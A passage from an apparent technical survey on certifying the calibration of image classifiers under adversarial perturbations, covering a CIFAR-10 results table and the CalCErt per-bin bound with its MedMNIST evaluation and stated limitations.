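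Their guarantees came from randomised smoothing, but a Lipschitz-bounded network could supply both kinds of guarantee from a single run. On CIFAR-10, the worst ECE they found rose steeply with the radius. The last column shows the better of two versions of a training method that uses calibration attacks.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
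|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The new training method also helped on three other datasets of small images, but on ImageNet the improvement was only one to two percentage points.

### CalCErt's bounds for each bin

A cheaper method works with an already trained network and doesn't need smoothing. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error separately for each confidence bin:

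error under attack ≤ error on clean data + sampling term + Lₖ · R.

Here R is the size of the attack and Lₖ is the largest local Lipschitz constant of the confidence among the bin's images. The sampling term is √(ln(40)/(2n)) for a bin with n images. With 200 images, a clean error of 0.05, Lₖ = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.1 = 0.246. The bound covers only images whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges to stay inside the bin under attack.

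The bound is not strictly a certificate. Fillioux and colleagues estimate Lₖ from the slope of the confidence at each image, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere within distance R. The sampling term accounts for the limited number of images but not for answers that an attack changes. If the estimate of Lₖ holds, an attack can change answers only in bins at or below 50% confidence.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a lightweight collection of medical images, with R = 0.1 and five kinds of perturbation. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the training images, its bound held for 90% to 99% of bins with the two smaller vision transformers. Two simpler methods use the error measured on perturbed images as the bound, and their bounds held for 34% to 48% of bins. With a ResNet-18, CalCErt's bound held for at least 95% of bins.

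The high coverage is partly due to loose bounds. For the two transformers, the bound and the measured error differed on average by 0.32 to 0.50, where the largest possible error is 1. On the three tasks with a shift between training and test images, the ResNet-18's coverage fell to 23–57%.

Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory and name several limitations. Some bins contain very few images, so they replaced the separate sampling terms with a single one for all bins. The local constants can be large enough to make the bound useless, and a bound on calibration doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. Training the network to have a small Lipschitz constant would tighten the bound, but they designed the method for networks that are already trained.
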